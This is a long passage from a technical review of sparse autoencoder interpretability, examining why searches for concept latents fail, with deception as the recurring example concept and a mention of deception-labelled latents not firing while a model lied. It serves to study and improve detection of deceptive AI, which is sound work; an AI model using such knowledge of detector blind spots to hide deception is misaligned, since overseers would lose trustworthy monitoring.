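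None of this shows which concepts are in the error. The linear part of the error could contain thousands of rare features or a few dense ones, and the remainder could contain curved features, distortions introduced by the autoencoder, or both. Even a small error can contain an important concept, because a feature that accounts for very little variance can still affect what the model does. To find out whether the error contains information about deception, researchers have to test for deception specifically, for example by comparing probes on the activations with probes on the reconstructions.

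Dorrell shows theoretically that a concept can stay entirely in the reconstruction error if it varies independently of the existing latents. But if a concept occurs only alongside another that has a latent, the ideal dictionary mixes part of it into that latent, as in feature hedging.

A very faint concept can stay there however large the dictionary becomes. Suppose the existing latents leave an error e on some token, and we add a latent that points along e and has the value a. With the L1 loss from the first section, the loss changes by

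a² − 2a‖e‖ + λa

This can be negative only if ‖e‖ is greater than λ/2. In the first section's example, the faint sarcasm had a strength of 0.2. If sarcasm were never stronger than that and the dictionary reconstructed everything else perfectly, no extra latent would help when λ was above 0.4. A smaller penalty would fix this, but it would also make more latents active.

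## Can a search miss a latent that the dictionary contains?

A search can miss a good latent for a concept because a dictionary may contain thousands or millions of latents, and the searcher usually reads only a few. Search methods rank latents by their labels, their values on chosen texts, their directions or their effects on the model's output, and each method can miss a latent that another would find.

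### One dictionary, two searches

The easiest way to search for a concept is to type a word such as "deception" into a search box and read the matching labels. This misses the right latent if its label is something like "characters keeping secrets". Searching by meaning helps with synonyms, but it can still miss a latent whose label is wrong.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how much better a search can do without relying on labels. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the labels on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labelled latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary responses to other instructions served as negative examples. The test set also had harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

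The researchers chose a latent for each concept in two ways. First, they took the latent whose label had supplied the concept. Second, they scored the dictionary's latents, without using the labels, on 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept, and kept the best one. They then tested both choices on about 72 new texts. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

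| Model and layer | Latent chosen by label | Latent chosen by labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.735 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.755 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.631 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.659 | 0.907 |
| Average | 0.695 | 0.917 |

The dictionary is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the search. Latents chosen by label ranked about 30% of pairs wrongly, compared with about 8% for latents chosen by data. A linear probe on the full activations scored 0.940, so choosing latents by data closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the label-chosen latents and the probe.

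Each concept was worded exactly like a label, which made keyword search easier because a synonym could not cause a miss. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost the same as the data-chosen latents, so some of those latents may respond to words associated with the concept and not to the concept itself. And since every concept came from an existing label, we can't use the results to estimate how often a search for some other concept would fail.

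The latents chosen by their labels may have done badly because the labels were wrong, or because the latents fired on only some of the texts that the labels describe.

### How labels go wrong

A language model usually writes the labels. In the basic method Peng and colleagues describe, the model compares texts on which the latent has a high value with texts on which it has a low value, and names what the high-value texts have in common. To score the label, a language model marks which texts in a set contain the named concept, and researchers check how well these marks agree with the latent's values.

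The strongest examples don't represent everything a latent does. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and that a latent for transit infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. If a concept appears only among the weaker activations, it won't be in the examples given to the labelling model. If the strongest examples have two themes, a short label may mention only one.

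Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, tried to recover these other meanings. Their method takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters, and has a language model label each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL responded to several things, including quantities and indefinite articles, although earlier work had suggested it might have only one meaning. The method does not cover the other 99% of activations.

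To test each label, the researchers had a language model write ten texts for it, then compared the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The scores are again AUROCs.

| Units | Earlier labelling method | PRISM, average label | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
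| Gemma Scope latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM helped with neurons, though taking the best of five labels gives it an advantage. For latents, every method scored close to chance. The paper's formula counts a tie as a failure, and a sparse latent is zero on most texts, so the measure may explain some of these low scores. Even so, the results give little reason to trust an untested label.

Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the poor result in their experiment to the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini had written most of the labels, which tended to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Someone searching for deception could easily overlook a relevant latent labelled "the word 'pretend'".

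### Specificity and sensitivity

Anthropic distinguishes specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. These correspond to precision and recall, respectively. A latent's top examples give information only about specificity. If a latent fired on one in five harmful requests and on nothing else, all its top examples would be harmful requests, and its label would probably be "harmful requests".

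Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts that contain the concept. Anthropic had Claude rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to four concepts, but too few were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that latent. For the other three concepts, the team found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using their labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts on which a latent fires, asked it for ten similar texts, and measured the latent's sensitivity as the share of new texts that made it fire. When they added the latent's label to the instructions, fewer of the new texts made it fire, apparently because labels were sometimes too general. On Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and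 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity declined with dictionary size in every design they tested, including Matryoshka autoencoders.

Some latents fired on far fewer of the new texts than average. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one large dictionary, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures, because people who compared 62 of the failed texts with the latents' real examples rated 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for texts on which the latents did fire.

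These figures probably overstate sensitivity in a real search. The study left out latents that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, as well as those that often stopped firing when their examples were shortened. Together these rules excluded 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries. The new texts also imitated each latent's examples, whereas a searcher's texts may express the concept differently. For example, researchers have found that latents labelled as related to deception did not fire while a model lied.

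### Searching with prompts

Templeton and colleagues mainly searched by reading the labels of the latents that were most active on a prompt, as they had for the London boroughs. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent was the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", names of specific bridges, and famous landmarks.

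Looking for a concept among a prompt's most active latents works less well when the prompt is not obviously about that concept. The researchers also tested the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". Switching off latents one at a time showed that those for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that mattered most to the answer. But the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active across the prompt and the California latent was the 97th, so anyone who read only the top ten would have missed both. Latents for some of the missing boroughs may have been missed for the same reason.

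Often the strongest latents on a prompt concern its grammar or punctuation. Templeton and colleagues therefore used sets of prompts, keeping latents that fired on all of them and on none of a set of contrasting prompts. This removes many irrelevant latents, but it can remove the right one too. If a latent has sensitivity s and the prompts are independent, the probability that it fires on all n of them is

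P(fires on all n) = sⁿ

With s = 0.86, about the average for the million-latent dictionaries above, a latent has only a 22% chance of firing on all ten prompts. A search that required at least seven of the ten would keep the latent 96% of the time.

A search that uses closely matched prompts can also miss a latent. Anthropic had Claude write pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they involved a given concept, such as one person deceiving another. A latent often fired on one prompt but not on another that fitted its apparent meaning equally well. For example, a "flower" latent might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another.

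The refusal study used a less strict method, ranking latents by the difference between their average values on texts with and without the concept. No single text can eliminate a latent this way, but the ranking favours latents with large values. For example, a latent for the concept that fires with a value of 3 on 20% of the positive texts and never on the others has a difference of 0.6. A formatting latent that averages 5 on the positive texts and 4 on the others has a difference of 1.0, so it ranks higher.

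### Matching directions

If the searcher already has a direction for the concept, such as the weights of a linear probe, they can look for latents that point the same way, even if those latents don't fire on the test texts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares this method with ranking latents by activation statistics for steering, which means strengthening a latent to push the model's output towards a concept. The latents with the best statistics were not the best set for steering, and latents whose directions resembled a probe's worked comparably well.

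A poor match in direction doesn't rule a latent out, because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose two features have directions 30 degrees apart. To read one without interference from the other, a probe has to point at right angles to the other feature. Its cosine similarity with the feature it reads is then

cos 60° = 0.5

A search that compared this probe with the decoder directions and required a similarity of 0.7 would reject a latent whose decoder pointed exactly along the right feature. Comparing the probe with encoder directions is fairer, since both are used to detect a feature in the activations, but absorption can distort the encoder. The first-letter experiments showed that latents that have absorbed part of a concept usually overlap very little with its probe.

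### Training a classifier on latents

With labelled texts, a searcher can test how well each latent predicts the concept, as Wu and colleagues did. A k-sparse probe can also find a group of latents that together cover the concept. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for security vulnerabilities by training a linear classifier on latent values for secure and vulnerable code.

Mistakes in the labelled data can make a search miss a good latent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents from Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. Users often leave out secondary topics, so a post about doctoral applications might mention Europe without a tag for it. A Europe latent would correctly fire on that post, but its score would fall as a result.

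A classifier for a group can also leave out a relevant latent. If two latents carry nearly the same information, a classifier with a limit on k gains little from using both. The one it leaves out might have more influence on the model's behaviour.

A latent that detects a concept well isn't always good for steering. In *AxBench*, the latents chosen by data steered slightly worse than those chosen by label, scoring 0.157 and 0.165 respectively on a scale from 0 to 2. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results, with latents that steered about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, in several forums. But their task was easier, because they kept only the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, while *AxBench* needed a latent for every concept on its list.

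### Ranking latents by their effect on output

A searcher who cares about behaviour can look for latents that change the model's answer. Setting each active latent to zero in turn measures this directly, but needs a separate run of the model each time. Templeton and colleagues used a faster estimate, called attribution:

attribution of latent i = zᵢ (g · dᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the latent's value, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens. In the Kobe Bryant example, the two tokens were "Sacramento" and "Albany". Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with three of the ten most active latents. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. For other prompts, the method mostly found latents for the wording of the input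 or output.

Attribution depends on the prompt and the two tokens the searcher compares. A search by attribution will miss a deception latent if the prompt gives the model no occasion to deceive, or if the deception doesn't affect the choice between those tokens.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined latents' effects without a prompt about the concept. They first listed the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most. The latent's input score is the share of the tokens on which it fires most strongly that are also on this list. For its output score, they greatly strengthened the latent while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked token on the list:

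output score = change in (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. A latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it made the model repeat the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write coherent sentences about hair, but none of its strongest activations were on words for hair. Someone who looked only at the strongest latents on the word "hair" could easily miss it.

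Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma 2 9B after filtering out latents with low output scores. With the strictest filter, the average steering score at layer 20 was 0.546, compared with 0.293 without a filter and 0.191 in the original study. At layer 31, the filter raised the average from 0.387 to 0.470. Output scores are therefore useful for choosing among latents, but part of the gain may come from leaving out concepts that had no good steering latent.

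An output score also depends on a latent promoting recognisable tokens. This suits hair better than deception, which has no particular vocabulary.

### Settings that can hide a latent

Even a good method can miss a latent if the searcher looks in the wrong place or combines its values badly.

- **Token.** A latent may fire in the middle of a sentence and be silent on the last token. Many also need a long context: Tian and colleagues found that many latents stopped firing on their own examples when they kept only ten tokens on either side.
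- **Layer.** In the Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Latents in between tended to score low on both, so neither score is much help in the middle layers, where researchers often look for abstract concepts.
- **Pooling.** To get one score per text, a searcher has to combine the values on its tokens. If a latent has a value of 10 on two tokens out of 200 and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 10 but its average is only 0.1.
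- **Threshold.** A high threshold discards weak but genuine activations, and a low one lets in unrelated text.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured the effect of the first and third choices, using linear directions for known concepts instead of latents. On a dataset of emotions, reading only the last token gave an F1 score of 0.21, averaging over all tokens gave 0.28, and using only the tokens with extremely high values gave 0.45. Detection got worse when they included values below the top 5–10% of those on tokens with the concept. The same may well apply to latents, but the experiment didn't test this.

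### Matches by chance

Methods that search through all the latents can also make the opposite error. Among a million latents, some will fit a small set of examples by luck. Suppose a searcher has n texts with the concept and n without it, and accepts any latent that fires on at least m of the positive texts and none of the negative ones. If N unrelated latents each fire independently on a share p of texts, the expected number of false matches is

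N × P(at least m of n) × (1 − p)ⁿ

With a million latents, p = 1%, n = 5 and m = 3, this gives about nine false matches. Doubling the number of texts, with n = 10 and m = 6, reduces that to about 0.0002. Some latents in real dictionaries fire much more often than 1% of the time and will produce more false matches.

In Jørgensen and Hansen's simulations, matching scores varied widely when a topic had fewer than about 40 positive examples, so they considered only tags with at least 50. They also tried 19 thresholds for each pair of latent and tag, which gave each pair more chances to score well by luck.

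The usual safeguard is to choose the latent on one set of texts and test it on another. Wu and colleagues did this, so luck in choosing the latents can't have inflated the 0.917. A searcher can also shuffle the labels and repeat the search to see what score luck alone produces. Neither check catches a flaw that all the texts share. For example, if every deceptive example is longer than every honest one, a latent that tracks position in the text will pass both.

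### What each method adds and costs

| Method | What it can find that others miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search over labels | Forms of the concept for which the searcher has no examples | Almost nothing once labels exist |
| Strongest latents on a prompt | Latents with wrong labels, if the searcher also checks their examples | One run of the model and some reading |
| Difference in average values | Latents that fire on only some of the examples | Two well-matched sets of texts |
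| Matching directions | Latents that stay silent on the test texts | A reliable direction for the concept |
| Classifier on one or k latents | Groups of latents, and good detectors with misleading labels | Labelled texts, with some kept for testing |
| Effect on output | Latents that influence an answer but have low values | One gradient per prompt, or a separate run for each latent |

Labelled data is often inexpensive. Generating the 144 training texts for a concept in *AxBench* cost less than one cent. For most forums, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole search within 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Testing output directly takes more computation, because computing output scores for a million latents requires a million short runs of the model. A searcher can reduce the number of runs by first filtering the latents with a generous cutoff on labelled data, but this would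 discard latents like the one for hair if they don't fire on the chosen texts.

For a concept like deception, the hardest part of a search is collecting good examples. Every method in the table except keyword search depends on the searcher's texts or on a direction that usually comes from such texts. Examples that cover only one form of deception therefore limit these searches, just as they limit an enriched dictionary.

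## When the right answer is known, how many concepts do dictionaries recover?

When a search of a language model's dictionary fails, we usually can't check whether the model has the concept. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases where they know the answer. Some study models trained on board games, where the rules determine what a good player must track. Others build artificial activations from directions they chose, then test whether an autoencoder recovers those directions.

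### Board games

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Even when a language model is trained only on lists of moves, linear probes can read the state of most squares from its activations. The model therefore has concepts of these square states, at least in the sense that probes can recover them.

An early experiment, posted online in 2024, tested whether a dictionary would contain concepts for the state of each square on an Othello board. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a disc belonging to the player about to move, or hold an opponent's disc, which makes 192 concepts. Probes detected 180 of them with an AUROC above 0.9. A dictionary of 1,024 latents explained 83% of the variance in the activations, but only nine of the 180 concepts had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9. All nine were about empty squares, which are easier to track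 because they depend only on whether anyone has played there, whereas a disc can change sides many times.

Using earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the count to 33. A search for one of the 180 concepts, chosen at random, would therefore have failed 95% of the time with the first dictionary and 82% of the time with the improved design. Both figures come from a small ReLU autoencoder and a model that got 5% of its legal-move predictions wrong, so they are weak evidence about current dictionaries. Single-square concepts may also be a poor target in later layers, where the model mostly needs to represent which moves are legal and latents may respond to combinations of neighbouring squares.

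*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to chess. The models studied predicted legal moves with high accuracy, which is good evidence that they tracked the board. The researchers compared latents with the contents of individual squares and simple strategic configurations, and found latents that detect such properties. They also introduced two new measures of dictionary quality and an improved training method.

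*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to dictionaries for Othello. It reports that sparse autoencoders gave more robust insight than linear probes into how the model combines features, while the probes mainly picked up features useful for classification. This finding and the less favourable one could both be right, since a dictionary can help explain how a model works and still lack latents for most squares.

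### A sentence-completion task

Ordinary language is harder to label than a board position. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used a task that earlier research had analysed in detail. GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" and has to continue with "Anna". The three attributes that matter are the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first.

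The researchers used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary, with one direction for each possible value. For a recipient called Anna, the direction is

u = mean(x on prompts where Anna is the recipient) − mean(x on all prompts)

Adding the overall average activation to the three directions that fit a prompt approximates that prompt's activation. To change the recipient from Anna to Mary, the researchers subtracted the Anna direction and added the Mary direction, then checked whether the model gave the same answer as it would with the activation from a prompt where Mary is the recipient. This shows how much control a good dictionary could offer, which sets a standard for judging sparse autoencoders.

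For every autoencoder, each edit removed one latent and added another. ReLU dictionaries trained on sentences from the task did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK dictionaries trained on the same sentences were competitive with it, especially when the researchers chose the best latents for each edit regardless of their meaning. ReLU dictionaries trained on general web text did worse than those trained on the task sentences.

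The comparison doesn't require a latent for each attribute value, which Makelov and colleagues considered too strict because several latents might represent "the recipient is Anna", each in a different context. Many latents had a clear meaning, with an F1 score above 0.8, but some of these meanings were combinations of attributes. A search for a single "Anna is the recipient" latent could therefore fail in a dictionary that was adequate for changing the recipient. However, the sentences all follow a few templates, so the task is much simpler than most of what a language model does.

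### Thousands of known directions

Artificial activations remove any doubt about which features are present. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions f in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations from them:

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it had the right size and sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's.

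In one version of the test, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about one in 16 examples to one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
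| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features in each example, which leaves training less freedom to find another solution. The other designs control sparsity only on average. When features occurred with unequal frequencies, almost all the recovered ones were among the most common. The Matryoshka design recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

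### Why good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the test with unequal frequencies, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others. Comparing the dictionaries by explained variance would not have revealed this difference.

Part of the reason is that rare features contribute very little variance. A feature's contribution is roughly proportional to its frequency, and in this test the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2. The most common fraction q of features therefore contributes a share of about

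1 − 10^(−4.3q)

With q = 0.08, this is 55%. The rarest half of the features contributes less than 1%, so an autoencoder could omit all of them with little effect on its score.

Rarity can't explain the failures with equal frequencies, though. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations accurately using the wrong directions. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary has the directions (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) instead. For an activation of (1, 0), with only the first feature present, the dictionary gives

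2.86 × (0.8, −0.6) + 2.14 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 0)

The reconstruction is perfect, as it would be for any other mixture of the two features. But the dictionary uses two latents where one should be enough. The sparsity penalty should push training away from this solution, but it may not be strong enough.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on activations built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. On average, at most about eight features were active at once. In some settings, certain features could appear only alongside others, to test whether the autoencoders would merge them. None of the autoencoders recovered the full set of features or merged a pair. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the fraction of latents active was 10 to 28 times the fraction of true features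 active.

A feature counted as recovered only if its best match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, which is a strict criterion. No setting recovered more than 3.6% of the features on average. The typical feature's best match had a similarity of only about 0.5–0.7, so a lower threshold wouldn't have raised recovery much. Doubling the length of training in one setting raised that similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. None of another 3,300 autoencoders, trained with the more usual small random batches, recovered the full set either, although a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to do so.

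Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features recovered in one setting from 0.1% to 3.6%. Plascencia tested only the oldest design, without any method for reviving dead latents, and notes that newer designs might do better.

### Correlated and hierarchical features

In a language model, some features tend to occur together and some are special cases of others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes both patterns. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Of all the features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, because the researchers expect any dictionary for a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features.

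The experiment tested five dictionary designs with L0 values from 15 to 45. Each latent was matched to the true feature closest in direction and scored on how well it detected that feature. Matryoshka dictionaries did best, but their average F1 score peaked at about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer cases but produced more false positives, as in the first-letter experiments on real models.

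The 0.88 overstates how well a search would do, because it is an average over latents, not features. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three-quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own. A search for a randomly chosen feature would therefore usually fail, however well the existing latents worked. A search for a common feature would be more likely to succeed.

In the same test, a matching pursuit autoencoder reconstructed the activations better than any other design but recovered features poorly. This design chooses its latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery declined. They concluded that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between feature directions.

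The ranking of designs isn't settled. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own autoencoders on this benchmark with an L0 of 20, Matryoshka came last of four designs. The average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The two teams used different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include standard TopK. They also used different measures. Averaging over latents favours a dictionary whose latents are accurate, while averaging over features favours one that covers more features.

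### A bad dictionary or a bad encoder?

If an autoencoder fails to detect a feature, its dictionary may lack the right direction, or the dictionary may have the direction but the encoder fails to activate the latent. In the second case, a searcher could keep the dictionary and use a better method to work out which latents should be active.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated the two problems by replacing one part at a time. Instead of an encoder, they used an algorithm called FISTA, which solves a new optimisation problem for every activation y:

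minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here W contains the dictionary's directions and h contains the latent values. FISTA starts with every value at zero, then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error and sets small ones back to zero. This is much slower than an encoder, which computes its answer in one step, but it doesn't depend on patterns the encoder picked up in training.

The researchers tested every method on combinations of features that never occurred together in training. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data paired feature 1 with feature 3. An encoder that had learned to use feature 2 as a sign of feature 1 would make mistakes on the test data.

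Given the true dictionary, with up to 10,000 features, FISTA recovered values that had a correlation of at least 0.83 with the true ones, and a classifier using them was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the active features. When FISTA instead used a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, it did hardly better than the autoencoder's own encoder. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and no method of choosing latents can correct that.

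The researchers also tried learning a dictionary with FISTA itself, alternating between estimating the latent values and updating the directions. This worked well with up to 500 features, and a classifier using the result was 92% accurate on the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With 10,000 features, the correlation with the true values fell to about 0.3. Learning the right directions was therefore the main obstacle for both methods. More training data helped the slower FISTA method but not the autoencoders.

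Engels and colleagues likewise gained little from a slower search with real dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that their slower method averaged 95.8% accuracy in text classification on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a probe on the activations. These differences are small, and because the true features are unknown, we can't tell from the accuracies which dictionary recovered more of them. The artificial tests suggest that a searcher who finds nothing should usually try another dictionary before a more sophisticated encoder.

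### Random baselines on real activations

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested whether the usual quality measures could at least distinguish a properly trained dictionary from one that had learned much less. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, then trained others with parts of the autoencoder held at or near random values. The results below are for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160.

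| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting points | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions random and fixed | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions random and fixed | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column measures how well concepts such as professions, languages and news topics are recognised, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. Labels for latents also predicted activations almost as accurately when the decoder stayed close to its starting point (88%) as they did with full training (90%).

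A latent in a partly random dictionary can look meaningful and pass a test on labelled data, partly because any large dictionary produces some matches by chance. So good scores don't guarantee that a dictionary has a latent for a given feature.

The comparison doesn't show that training achieves nothing. In the second version, the researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still permits a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, because

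0.8² + 0.6² = 1

for two perpendicular directions. Such a dictionary could have learned a lot. The versions with fixed random directions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Across all their models and layers, full training had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons of single-latent accuracy and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Makelov and colleagues, too, found that fixing the decoder at random directions made their edits much worse. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the measures and not of sparse autoencoders in general.

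### How reliable are the measures?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the measures in SAEBench, in part by running each one five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. For the accuracy of the best single latent, comparisons of single runs were reliable only when two dictionaries differed by at least 0.035. In the table above, the fully trained dictionary and the one with fixed random decoder directions differ by 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but this measure is still poorly suited to showing whether the two dictionaries differ. A newer version of the measure, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, needs a difference of only 0.004.

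Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on the artificial features from SynthSAEBench and compared their scores with how well they recovered the true directions. Chanin measured recovery by pairing each latent with a different feature and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs.

| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | Whether a single latent can detect a feature | 0.70 |
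| Sparse probing, four latents | The same for a small group | 0.76 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | Whether removing latents affects one concept but not similar ones | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | Whether removing latents corrects a biased classifier | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | The same with more latents removed | −0.64 |

Sparse probing, which resembles an ordinary search with labelled data, performed best. Targeted probe perturbation was useless at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 latents, but still ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on the latter two measures could also fall as training continued. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using these two measures.

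With sparse probing on groups of 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary could detect individual features with over 99% accuracy, provided the features were common enough for the dictionary to be expected to cover them. Yet the average similarity between latents and features ranged from just 0.56 to 0.79. A group of latents can evidently detect a feature very well even if none of them points in exactly the right direction, so high probing accuracy doesn't show that any single latent matches the feature. The low recovery rates in the artificial tests therefore don't necessarily mean that a search will fail, at least for someone who has labelled examples and accepts a group of latents.

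That 99% comes from test sets in which half the examples contain the feature. If a feature occurs once in 10,000 tokens and the classifier wrongly fires on 1% of the others, it produces about 100 false alarms for every real case.

### Is artificial data a fair test?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that their artificial activations are easier to decompose than real ones, because the features are independent and the autoencoder has the right size and sparsity. They wouldn't expect an autoencoder that fails on these activations to do better in a more realistic test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly describe their benchmark as a best case, since every feature in it is a direction. They therefore reject the explanation that sparse autoencoders do badly only because language models store some concepts in other ways.

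But artificial data can also be harder, because it may pack too many features into too little space. In the experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it became possible to identify k active features out of N once the activation had at least about

2k ln(N/k)

dimensions. Applying this rule to the other artificial tests gives very different results.

| Test | Features | Active at once | Dimensions available | Dimensions needed by the rule |
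|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 203 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 8 | 64 | 55 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 420 |

By this standard, the test with 3,200 features is too crowded to identify the active features reliably, even with the true dictionary. That probably contributed to the poor results, but it can't fully explain them, because TopK learned 99.9% of the directions in the same space when all features were equally common. The largest test has plenty of room. Its neighbouring features overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

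The best evidence that tests on artificial data are relevant is that they reproduce patterns from real models. In SynthSAEBench, as in language models, Matryoshka dictionaries detect concepts well despite mediocre reconstruction, and linear probes outperform latents. But not every result carries over. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK was far ahead of other designs on artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B, however, partly random versions of TopK were as competitive with the fully trained version as they were for other designs. The researchers concluded that TopK's advantage came from the simplified set-up.

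Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated and how many are special cases of others. Changing settings like these can move the share of recovered features from almost none to almost all, so we can't use a recovery rate from artificial data to estimate how often a search in a real model will miss a concept.

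## What does it show when a linear probe finds a concept and no latent does?

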